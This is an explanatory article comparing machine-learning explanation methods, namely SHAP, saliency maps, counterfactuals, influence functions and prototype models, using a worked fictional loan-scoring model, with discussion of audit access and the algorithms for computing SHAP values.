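# Explanation methods in machine learning: SHAP, saliency maps, counterfactual explanations, influence functions and prototype models compared

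## The five methods and a small loan model for comparing them

Explanation methods in machine learning are procedures for finding out why a trained model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Researchers call the field explainable AI (XAI) or interpretable machine learning. It exists because many models are too large for anyone to understand by reading them. Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025) notes that a single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications. Developers use explanations to look for faults. A regulator may need them to check that a lender obeys the law, and a rejected applicant may want to know the reason for the decision.

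In a September 2025 technical specification, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define a system as explainable if some particular group of people can understand why it behaves as it does (ISO/IEC, 2025). The definition is right to include the audience, since a table of numbers that helps an engineer may be useless to a loan applicant.

Surveys such as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cover five families of methods together. SHAP and saliency maps score the inputs, counterfactual explanations give a changed input that would alter the decision, influence functions score the training examples, and prototype models compare a case with stored examples. Some of the mathematics is much older than the field. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula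 behind SHAP to Shapley's work of 1953 and influence functions to statistical work by Cook and Weisberg in 1980. Gradient-based saliency maps date from 2013, while SHAP itself and the adaptation of influence functions to modern models date from 2017.

### A loan model with two features

In machine learning, a model is a formula or program that turns inputs into an output. Each input is called a feature, such as a person's income, one pixel of an image, or one word of a text. The output is called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future.

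A fictional lender uses a model that predicts a repayment score from two features, income and debt. Both are in standard units, which measure how many standard deviations a value is above or below the average. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls these Z-scores. An income of +1 is one standard deviation above average, and a debt of −1 is one below. The training cases are the lender's records of four past borrowers, A to D, and the label for each is the borrower's known repayment score.

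The lender chooses a linear model, meaning one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt

The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are the model's parameters, and training means finding good values for them. *Linear regression*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, fits the same kind of formula to data on seven cars. The result is miles per gallon = 34 − 4.6 × weight in thousands of pounds, which predicts 15.6 miles per gallon for a 4,000-pound car.

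The lender needs a measure of error, called the loss, to choose between candidate values. Least squares, the most common choice for linear models, squares each case's residual (recorded score minus predicted score) and adds up the squares. A model that predicted the average score of 5 for everyone would have residuals of +5, −1, −1 and −3, and a loss of 36.

A computer can lower the loss by following its gradient. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that can vary, and each slope is the rate at which the result rises when that quantity alone goes up slightly. Suppose training starts with all three parameters at zero, where the loss is 136. The slopes at that point are −40 for b, −16 for w₁ and +16 for w₂. Raising b and w₁ and lowering w₂ will therefore reduce the loss. If the computer moves each parameter downhill by a tenth of its slope, the parameters become 4, 1.6 and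 −1.6, and the loss drops to 9.28. A second step of the same kind gives 4.8, 1.92 and −1.92, with a loss of about 4.21. The steps keep shrinking, and the parameters settle at 5, 2 and −2, where every slope is zero and the loss is 4:

score = 5 + 2 × income − 2 × debt

No other linear formula has a lower loss on these four cases. Google's *Linear regression* explains in its pages on gradient descent that the loss surface of a linear model is convex, like a bowl with a single bottom, so training that has converged has found the lowest loss. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this.

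| Training case | Income | Debt | Recorded score | Model's score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The lender approves a loan at a score of 6 or more. A new applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 1. The model gives a score of 5 + 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = 4. This is two points short, so the lender refuses the loan, and this refusal is the decision to explain.

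For every applicant, one more unit of income raises the score by 2, and one more unit of debt lowers it by 2. The weights are this easy to interpret partly because income and debt happen to have a correlation of exactly zero among the four borrowers. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that weights stop being a good guide to each feature's contribution when the features are correlated. In a real loan book, income and debt would probably be correlated to some extent, making it harder to say which accounts for a score.

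The residuals are +1 where income and debt have opposite signs and −1 where the signs agree, so the formula would reproduce all four recorded scores exactly if the lender subtracted one more term, income × debt. That model would give the applicant 3.5 instead of 4, and the lender would still refuse, though on slightly different grounds. Four records are too few to tell whether the extra term reflects anything about borrowers or just fits noise. Molnar's chapter calls this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film with its incompatible accounts of one murder: several models can perform about equally well and yet have different interpretations. An explanation of the refusal therefore explains one particular model, which may or may not be right about borrowers.

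### What each method returns

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) returns one number per feature. The numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score over a chosen set of comparison cases, called the reference data. An analyst uses SHAP to learn how much income and debt each moved this applicant's score away from that average.

A saliency map also scores the parts of the input, most often the pixels of an image, and displays the scores as a heat map or as marked text. It shows which parts the output depends on most strongly. For a model with two features, the map is just two numbers. Many saliency maps use a gradient that measures how the prediction changes as the features vary, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input. The gradient used in training is different because it measures how the loss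 changes as the parameters vary.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the application that the lender would have approved, usually one that differs from the original as little as possible. It shows the applicant what would have had to be different. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes counterfactuals, of which there may be several good ones, from gradients and SHAP, which yield a single explanation for a given model and input.

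Counterfactuals also differ from the scoring methods because they explain the decision rather than the score. A person chose the cut-off of 6; the model didn't learn it in training. If the lender lowered it to 4, the applicant would get the loan and a counterfactual would have no refusal to reverse, but the SHAP values for the score would stay the same. Someone auditing the lender has to decide early on whether to explain the score or the decision.

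Influence functions explain a prediction in terms of the training data rather than the features. For each of the borrowers A to D, they give a single number that estimates how the applicant's score would change if that borrower had counted slightly more or less in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes this as the hypothetical effect of giving an example more weight or removing it. The method suits questions about where a prediction came from, such as whether it results from one mistaken record.

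A prototype model finds the stored examples that a new case most resembles and bases its prediction on them. It returns those examples and how closely the case resembles each one. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, sum up the question this method answers as "What case does this data resemble?" The loan formula cannot produce this output because it contains only three parameters and no borrower records. The lender would have to build a different model, which could use the same four borrowers as its stored examples.

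These families produce different outputs but have much in common. Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring features and scoring training examples are versions of one problem, and that researchers use the same three techniques for both: changing something and observing the output, taking gradients, and fitting a simple linear approximation. They add a third version, scoring a network's internal parts, such as single neurons. This is called mechanistic interpretability and lies outside the five families.

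### Local and global, post hoc and built in

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs or a whole population. "The lender refused this applicant because of her debt" is a local explanation, while the formula with its weights of 2 and −2 is global because it holds for every applicant. SHAP values, saliency maps and counterfactuals are local in their basic form, though analysts often combine many of them to describe the whole model. Influence functions, in the form described above, also explain one prediction, although the examples they score come from the entire training set. A prototype model offers both kinds, since its list of stored examples applies to the whole model and each comparison with a new case explains one prediction.

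A post hoc explanation comes from an analysis run after training. A built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation, and other writers use "intrinsic", "inherent", "by design" or "ante hoc" to mean roughly the same thing. Prototype models have built-in explanations, and the other four methods are post hoc. Mumuni and Mumuni write that a post hoc explanation may not reflect the true basis of a prediction, while building the explanation in improves faithfulness (the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes) but can reduce accuracy. They also note that simple models do about as well as complex ones on simple problems, so building the explanation in doesn't always reduce accuracy.

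*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats scope and stage as independent axes, so a local method need not be post hoc, although most methods in that specialty are both. *GFGE* (2026) points to hybrids that fit several categories at once, such as counterfactuals guided by feature scores. The word "prototype" is also used more loosely for representative cases that analysts sometimes pick out of a dataset to get an overview of it, which Molnar lists as a global post hoc method. These cases play no part in the model's computation, so they lack the faithfulness that a prototype model can offer.

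The related term "black box" causes trouble in audits. ISO/IEC (2025) gives it two meanings in a March 2025 draft specification. A closed box is a system from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one whose workings are unintelligible even to people who can inspect them. The loan model is a closed box if the lender keeps the formula secret, but it is never an opaque one. A large neural network with published weights is opaque but not closed.

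### What access each method needs

What an auditor can compute depends on what the owner of the model is willing to hand over.

| Method | What one output describes | Post hoc or built in | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | One prediction | Post hoc | Queries, plus reference data |
| Saliency map | One prediction | Post hoc | Gradients, or queries alone for some maps |
| Counterfactual explanation | One prediction | Post hoc | Queries |
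| Influence function | Effect of training examples on one prediction | Post hoc | Training data, parameters and gradients of the loss |
| Prototype model | One comparison; the stored set describes the whole model | Built in | Control over training |

With query access, the weakest form, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Methods that need only queries are model-agnostic, because they work on any predictive model, while model-specific methods use the model's internals. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives SHAP as an example of a model-agnostic method and saliency maps as an example of a model-specific one. Gradient-based saliency maps do use the model's internals, but occlusion, an early saliency technique, needs only queries. It covers parts of an image with grey squares and records how the prediction changes.

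An auditor can recover the lender's small model with three applications if they know that the formula is linear and receive scores rather than only approvals or refusals. Income 0 and debt 0 gives 5, income 1 and debt 0 gives 7, and income 0 and debt 1 gives 3. The first score is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights for income and debt. This approach takes much more computation with images. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the features one by one takes at least as many runs as there are features, whereas a gradient takes one or a few forward and backward passes through the network.

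An outsider cannot recover the training data by querying the model. If the four borrowers' recorded scores had been 9, 5, 5 and 1, least squares would have produced the same formula with no residuals, and the outsider could not tell which set of scores the model was trained on. Such a person cannot use influence functions, and can use prototypes only if the lender agrees to train a new model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) name these differences in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means queries only. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the weights, the gradients and the ability to train the model further. Training data, code and documentation are classed separately as "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box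 access. An auditor who writes only "we had white-box access" therefore leaves it unclear whether influence functions were possible. According to the 2026 paper, the model's owner typically has white-box access, while an outside regulator called in after an incident typically has black-box access. The regulator therefore tends to have fewer methods available than the owner, despite having more reason to doubt the model.

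What Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access would narrow that gap. Auditors could run whatever analyses they like on the system but could not copy its parameters. This would allow gradient-based saliency maps, and also influence functions if the owner supplied the training data. Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations from queries alone are often unreliable, though this warning does not apply equally to every query-based method. Molnar describes SHAP values as estimates on top of the model and considers them less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions, whereas counterfactuals reflect the model's raw predictions. Anyone who can query the loan model can test a proposed counterfactual by submitting it as a new application and seeing whether the score reaches 6.

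## Computing and reading SHAP values

The loan applicant scored 4, and the lender's four past borrowers average 5. SHAP divides this difference of −1 between the applicant's income and debt. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a group's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the winnings are the prediction minus the average.

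### Shapley's formula

The calculation starts from a value function v(S), which assigns a number to every group S of features. For SHAP, that number is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the reference data. With the four borrowers as reference data and only income in the group, the analyst sets income to 0.5, fills in each borrower's debt in turn, and gets scores of 8, 4, 8 and 4, which average 6. The table gives v(S) for every group, first with all four borrowers as reference data and then with borrower A alone.

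| Features kept at the applicant's values | v with all four borrowers | v with borrower A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Income | 6 | 8 |
| Debt | 3 | 5 |
| Income and debt | 4 | 4 |

The analyst then adds the features one at a time and notes how far each one moves the average. The average over all four borrowers is 5. Adding income first raises it to 6, and adding debt then lowers it to 4, so income contributes +1 and debt −2. If debt comes first, the average falls to 3 and then rises to 4, so the contributions are the same. A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which is +1 for income and −2 for debt. The two values sum to −1, which is the whole gap between 5 and 4.

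The order matters when features interact. The larger loan formula, which also subtracts income × debt, gives the applicant 3.5. Its average over the four borrowers is again 5, and it again gives 6 when only income is kept and 3 when only debt is kept. If income comes first, it contributes +1 and debt −2.5. If debt comes first, it contributes −2 and income +0.5. The averages are +0.75 for income and −2.25 for debt. The interaction lowers this applicant's score by half a point, and the rule assigns a quarter of a point of that reduction to each feature.

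Ten features can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but many of those orders have the same group of features ahead of the one in question. Shapley's formula collects them:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second is the change in the average when feature i joins S. With two features, both fractions are ½.

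Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four of the following properties, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states in terms of features. The shares add up to the full amount (efficiency). Features that add the same to every group get equal shares (symmetry), and a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero (the dummy property). If two value functions are added together, each feature's share under the combined function is the sum of its shares under the two (additivity).

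The proof breaks any value function into pieces, each nonzero only when all the features in one group are present. The first three properties require each piece's value to be split equally among the features in its group, with nothing for the others. By additivity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares. The larger loan formula has three such pieces: +1 for income, −2 for debt, and −0.5 that appears only when both are present.

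Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP under that name and gave a different set of properties. Local accuracy requires the starting average plus the values to equal the prediction. Missingness requires a value of zero for any feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every group as before. According to Lundberg and Lee, only Shapley's formula has all three properties, and symmetry need not be listed separately because it follows from consistency.

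That last step is wrong. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a rule that has the three properties but isn't Shapley's. The rule adds features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. Suppose v is 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features alone, and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, and Shapley's formula gives each 1.5, but the fixed order gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Van Batenburg's corrected theorem restores symmetry as a requirement and limits the symmetry and consistency conditions to features that are present in the input. The mistake doesn't affect computed SHAP values, since Shapley's formula is symmetric, but an auditor should not cite the original three properties as proof that SHAP is the only reasonable choice.

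A larger gap in any such proof is that the theorems start from a given value function and don't determine which one to use. The analyst still has to choose the output, the reference data and the treatment of missing features, and each choice can change the answer.

### Choosing the output and the reference data

SHAP works on any numerical output. For a classifier with several classes, the analyst picks one class and explains that class's score. The lender would most naturally explain either the repayment score or the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

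Explaining the decision instead of the score gives different SHAP values. Only one of the four borrowers, A, would get a loan, so the average approval is 0.25. Keeping the applicant's income and varying her debt leads to approval half the time, while keeping her debt and varying her income never does. The SHAP values are therefore +0.125 for income and −0.375 for debt, which together take the average of 0.25 down to her result of 0. Debt's value is three times the size of income's, compared with twice the size for the score.

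For the same model and applicant, changing the reference data can change the sign of a SHAP value as well as the proportions. With borrower A as the only comparison, the starting point is A's score of 9. The last column of the table shows that income lowers the score by 1 and debt lowers it by 4, whichever comes first, so their SHAP values are −1 and −4, which take the score from 9 to 4. Income now counts against the applicant, although it counted in her favour when she was compared with all four borrowers.

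For a linear model the reason is easy to see, because Lundberg and Lee's formula for that case reduces each SHAP value to the weight times the distance from the reference mean. The applicant's income of 0.5 is above the four borrowers' mean of 0, giving 2 × 0.5 = +1. It is below A's income of 1, giving 2 × (−0.5) = −1. (The published formula also sets the starting value equal to the model's constant, here 5. That is correct for the four borrowers, whose means are zero, but against A the starting value has to be 9.)

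Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. Comparing the applicant with the four borrowers explains why she scored below the average borrower. Comparing her with Borrower A, the only one the model approves, explains what separates her from a successful applicant, which a refused applicant probably cares about more. If the lender writes to her that her income "counted in her favour", that is true under one comparison and false under the other, and she has no way to tell which one the lender used.

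The choice of reference data also gives the lender some room to pick a flattering answer. An auditor should therefore fix the reference data before seeing the results, or at least ask for the values under more than one reference. Sarpong and Commey list four common references: an input of all zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, and a neutral version of the input such as a blurred image. They argue that a score has no meaning apart from the assumptions behind it, which the loan example supports, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions.

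A SHAP value is also not a rate of change. Income's values of +1 and −1 both come from a model in which each extra unit of income raises the score by 2. A positive value for income doesn't mean the applicant earns enough, and a negative value for debt doesn't show how much she would need to pay off.

### What to do about missing features

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so the analyst has to fill in values for the features outside the group S. There are two main ways to do this. Marginal averaging, also called interventional averaging, draws the missing values from the reference data without regard to the fixed features. Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the fixed features. The two methods agree when the features are independent, as they are among the four borrowers.

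Suppose instead that the lender has a large population in which income and debt still average zero but have a correlation of 0.5, and that the expected value of either feature is half the value of the other. An applicant with an income of 0.5 then has an expected debt of 0.25, so keeping income alone gives 5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5. Her debt of 1 implies an expected income of 0.5, so keeping debt alone gives 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. This equals her actual score because her income is in fact 0.5. Income therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional SHAP values of +0.25 for income and −1.25 for debt.

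Marginal averaging over the same population still gives +1 and −2, since a linear model's marginal values depend only on the means. Here are the loan explanations so far:

| Output | Reference data | Averaging | Start | Income | Debt | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Four borrowers | Marginal | 5 | +1 | −2 | 4 |
| Score | Borrower A | Marginal | 9 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Approval (1 or 0) | Four borrowers | Marginal | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
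| Score | Correlated population | Marginal | 5 | +1 | −2 | 4 |
| Score | Correlated population | Conditional | 5 | +0.25 | −1.25 | 4 |

Conditional averaging can give a nonzero value to a feature the model doesn't use. If the lender dropped income and used score = 5 − 2 × debt, income would still carry information about debt in the correlated population, so the conditional values for this applicant would be −0.25 for income and −1.75 for debt. Marginal averaging would give income a value of zero.

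Marginal averaging is the safer choice for auditing whether a model uses a particular feature, such as an applicant's age. A nonzero conditional value might mean that the model uses age, or only that age is associated with another feature the model uses. Conditional averaging is better for measuring how much each feature reveals about the score in the actual population, but it is harder to carry out because the analyst has to estimate how the missing features are distributed for every combination of fixed ones.

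The name SHAP covers both the conditional and marginal versions, partly because of the original paper. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, then assume independent features to make the computation manageable, which amounts to marginal averaging. Readers can't tell from the phrase "we computed SHAP values" alone which version was used.

Marginal averaging also has a serious weakness. It combines feature values from different cases, and when features are correlated, the combination may never occur in reality. Sarpong and Commey give the example of two features that are always equal. To explain the input (1, 1) against (0, 0), the analyst must run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which no real case resembles. In lending, such an input might be an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. This does little harm with the loan formula, which behaves the same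 way everywhere. But a neural network's output on such inputs may be more or less arbitrary, because nothing in training constrained it, and the SHAP values include those arbitrary outputs.

Some combinations of feature values are impossible by definition. In records of network traffic, for example, certain flags apply only to the TCP protocol, and the longest packet cannot be shorter than the average one. Marginal averaging ignores such rules. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that look for attacks in these records. They wrote the rules down and, when using KernelSHAP (a sampling algorithm described below), repaired each filled-in record to follow them before running the model. They also changed the reference data to harmless traffic.

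Their main theoretical result is that if two models agree on every input that obeys the rules, a method that queries only such inputs must return the same explanation for both. Ordinary SHAP does not guarantee this. Two intrusion detectors could treat all possible traffic identically and still get different SHAP values, only because their outputs differ on impossible records. Someone could exploit this to hide what a model does, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models detected SHAP's artificial inputs and fooled the method.

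Across four datasets, the average faithfulness score for a neural network fell only slightly, from 0.63 with standard SHAP to 0.62 with the rule-aware version. The same change lowered the score of LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around one case, from 0.28 to −0.07. I would not conclude from the SHAP figures that impossible inputs are harmless.

The score comes from replacing the top-ranked features with their averages and checking how the output changes. This replacement can itself produce records that break the rules. For TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP, the versions for trees and neural networks, the researchers changed only the reference data and did not repair any records. A record can also follow every written rule and still be one that no network would produce.

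### Algorithms and their cost

Computing SHAP values exactly requires v for every group of features. Two features make 4 groups, 20 make about a million, and each further feature doubles the number. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Beyond that, the analyst has to sample or use the model's structure.

The simplest sampling method draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time in each order, and averages each feature's contributions. The estimates are correct on average, and their error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

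KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples groups instead of orders. It treats the SHAP values as the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. Each group of size s gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one has a weight of 0.1 and a group of five about 0.0014, so groups with very few or nearly all of the features count most. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full one. In practice this means that the regression must match them exactly, which makes the values add up to the gap.

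In the larger loan formula, the two values must add up to 3.5 − 5 = −1.5. Income alone moves the average by +1 and debt alone by −2, a total of −1. The two groups have equal weight, so least squares splits the remaining −0.5 evenly between the two values. This gives +0.75 and −2.25, the same values as averaging over the orders. The regression always gives the exact SHAP values if the analyst includes every group, and an estimate if the analyst uses a sample of groups.

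With 2,000 sampled groups and 100 reference cases, KernelSHAP runs the model 200,000 times for one explanation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimated how long sampling would take for its experiments on a kidney disease dataset with 333 features. Getting the standard deviation below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect would take almost two days of processor time, or more than three years for values that also cover interactions between pairs of features.

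The same paper describes TreeSHAP, which avoids sampling for models made of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and each branch ends in a leaf that gives an output. Because all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same output, the algorithm can keep track of all the groups of features at once as it works down the branches. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than doubling with every feature. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) made the running time grow with the depth instead of its square. TreeSHAP's results are exact, so running it twice gives the same values.

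TreeSHAP values are exact for a particular value function, and TreeSHAP offers two. The interventional mode uses marginal averaging over reference data that the analyst supplies. The path-dependent mode needs no separate reference data. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went down each, which roughly approximates conditional averaging. The two modes give different values when features are correlated, so an auditor should find out which one the software used.

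The Saabas method, an older shortcut for trees, is faster because it uses only the order in which the tree splits on features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed that it lacks consistency, meaning that a feature's score can go down when the model is changed to depend more on that feature.

Neural networks have no equivalent of TreeSHAP. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internals to estimate SHAP values faster, but the results are generally still approximate. Computing the exact values for a neural network is #P-hard, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that is fast in every case.

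Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm in *Verified SHAP* that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a feature's SHAP value. It starts with all the groups of features together and calculates limits on how much the feature could contribute to any of them, using a technique from software that proves safety properties of neural networks. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm splits the groups into those that contain some other feature and those that don't, and computes new limits for each half. The bounds on the SHAP value tighten as the splitting continues, and the analyst can stop once they are tight enough. Where the network behaves linearly across a whole set of groups, the bounds meet without further splitting.

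In tests on tabular data, the algorithm found exact values for networks with up to 25 features, and the largest took about five minutes. For one dataset with 60 features, it computed every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. Ordinary enumeration was faster for up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. But the number of features is a poor guide to difficulty. The algorithm failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, yet it found exact values for an image divided into 64 squares in 34 seconds, because the network's output was the same for many of the groups.

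Boetius and colleagues bound the actual SHAP value for one case. If the lower bound for debt is above zero, debt's value is positive, and a rerun with a different random sample won't change that. This is worth a few minutes of computing for a disputed decision. The error bounds that statisticians derive for sampling methods are different. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), for example, bounds part of the error of KernelSHAP and of a newer relative, LeverageSHAP, on average over random samples. Sampling is still much quicker for routine use, and repeating the estimate several times gives a rough idea of how far it can be trusted.

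This precision doesn't help with the earlier choices, such as which borrowers to compare against. A tight bound on income's SHAP value against the four borrowers does not bound its value against borrower A.

### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

Even exact SHAP values can mislead a reader who takes them as a ranking of which features decided the outcome. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a tree that has two features, each either 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1.

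The case to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output also stays at 1, whatever the value of feature 2. Most people would expect feature 1 to get all the credit.

If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Keeping feature 1 at 1 gives an average of 1, keeping feature 2 at 1 gives 5/4, and keeping both at 1 gives 1. Feature 1 therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first and subtracts 1/4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0, even though keeping it at 1 guarantees the output. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1/4, which is the entire gap between the output and the average.

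This line of criticism began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which showed that exact Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. In this literature, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) added that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change the prediction. Later examples include continuous models, so the problem isn't confined to small trees with abrupt jumps.

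Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. For the tree, v is 1 for feature 1 alone and for both features together, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets a corrected score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0, as intuition suggests.

One reply is that SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee present it, explains how to get from the average output to the actual one, and does not measure what guarantees a prediction. On that reading, feature 1 gets zero because two effects cancel. Computing the values against one reference case at a time shows this. Against (0, 0), feature 1 gets +1/2 and feature 2 gets +1. Against (0, 1), feature 1 gets −1/2 and feature 2 gets 0. The other two reference cases already have an output of 1, so there is no difference to explain and both features get 0.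 Averaging the four results gives 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2.

The reply is a sound defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't justify the common practice of reading a value near zero as "this feature played no part". The dummy property guarantees that a feature with no effect gets zero, but a feature that does have an effect can also get zero. An analyst who finds a surprisingly small value can look at the separate reference cases, as above, or change the feature and run the model again. Changing feature 1 to 0 in the tree moves the output from 1 to 3/2, which shows that the feature matters.

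It is less clear how often the two kinds of score disagree in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and from nuSHAP, their tool for estimating corrected scores, on eleven datasets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, with a focus on the top few features. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on another small one, but close to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They saw "essentially no correlation" overall, which overstates the case given the first two results. The disagreement shows that SHAP can't stand in for a guarantee, but not which ranking is wrong, since the scores measure different things.

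The corrected scores depend on which feature values count as possible. In the loan refusal example, suppose that incomes and debts can range only from −1 to +1, as they do among the four borrowers. With a debt of 1, even the highest income gives a score of 5, so debt alone guarantees refusal. Debt gets a corrected score of 1, and income gets 0. If incomes can go as high as 1.5, an applicant with the same debt could reach 6 and get the loan. Neither feature then guarantees refusal without the other, and each gets ½. Someone has to choose the range of possible incomes, and that choice can matter as much here as the choice of reference data does for SHAP.

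## Making and testing saliency maps

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which is far too many for computing exact SHAP values, and even estimating them by sampling is slow. Most saliency maps use gradients instead, because calculating one gradient covers every pixel.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The simplest map is the gradient itself. If S(x) is the model's score for one class on the input x, the map is

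M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

with one slope per feature. For the loan score it is (2, −2), income first. These are just the formula's two weights, so the map is the same for every applicant and can't show why one person got a loan and another didn't.

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives a map called gradient times input:

x × ∂S(x)/∂x

For this applicant, gradient times input is (0.5 × 2, 1 × −2) = (1, −2). The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how fast the score would move if a feature changed a little, and it is equal in size for income and debt. Gradient times input measures contribution, meaning how much of the present score each feature supplies, and debt's contribution is twice the size of income's. The applicant can use the gradient to see whether a small pay rise would help, and gradient times input to see what pulled her score down.

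A feature's contribution depends on what zero represents. Suppose the lender recorded income in dollars, with a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. The applicant earns 45,000, the weight becomes 0.0002 per dollar, and income's contribution is 9 instead of 1, because zero now means no income rather than average income. Her score is still 4, because the model's constant has dropped from 5 to −3. In images, zero usually means black. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that gradient times input can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises it.

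Both maps also depend on which output the analyst chooses. The lender's decision is 0 for every score below 6, so a small change in this applicant's income or debt leaves it at 0, and its gradient is (0, 0). The gradient of the score is therefore more useful here. With image classifiers, analysts usually use the class score before softmax, the step that turns class scores into probabilities. After softmax, a pixel can look important for "dog" only because it lowers the score for "cat". For a model that gives written answers to questions about pictures, *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses the log-likelihood of the model's own answer.

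The way a saliency map is coloured also affects what readers can see in it. Smilkov and colleagues found that maps of photographs were clearer when they used the absolute values of the gradients, and that a few extreme pixels could turn the rest of the map almost black unless they capped the values at about the 99th percentile. Without signs, the loan gradient becomes (2, 2), which no longer shows that debt counts against the applicant.

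### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a pixel's slope can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they averaged the map over many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues preferred the results with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye, so they showed that the maps look better, but not that they are more faithful to the model. The method assumes that the swings in slope are meaningless and that the noisy copies represent the original fairly. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some copies fall outside the valid range of pixel values, which puts new noise into the map. SmoothGrad changes nothing on the loan formula, because the slopes are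 the same at every point.

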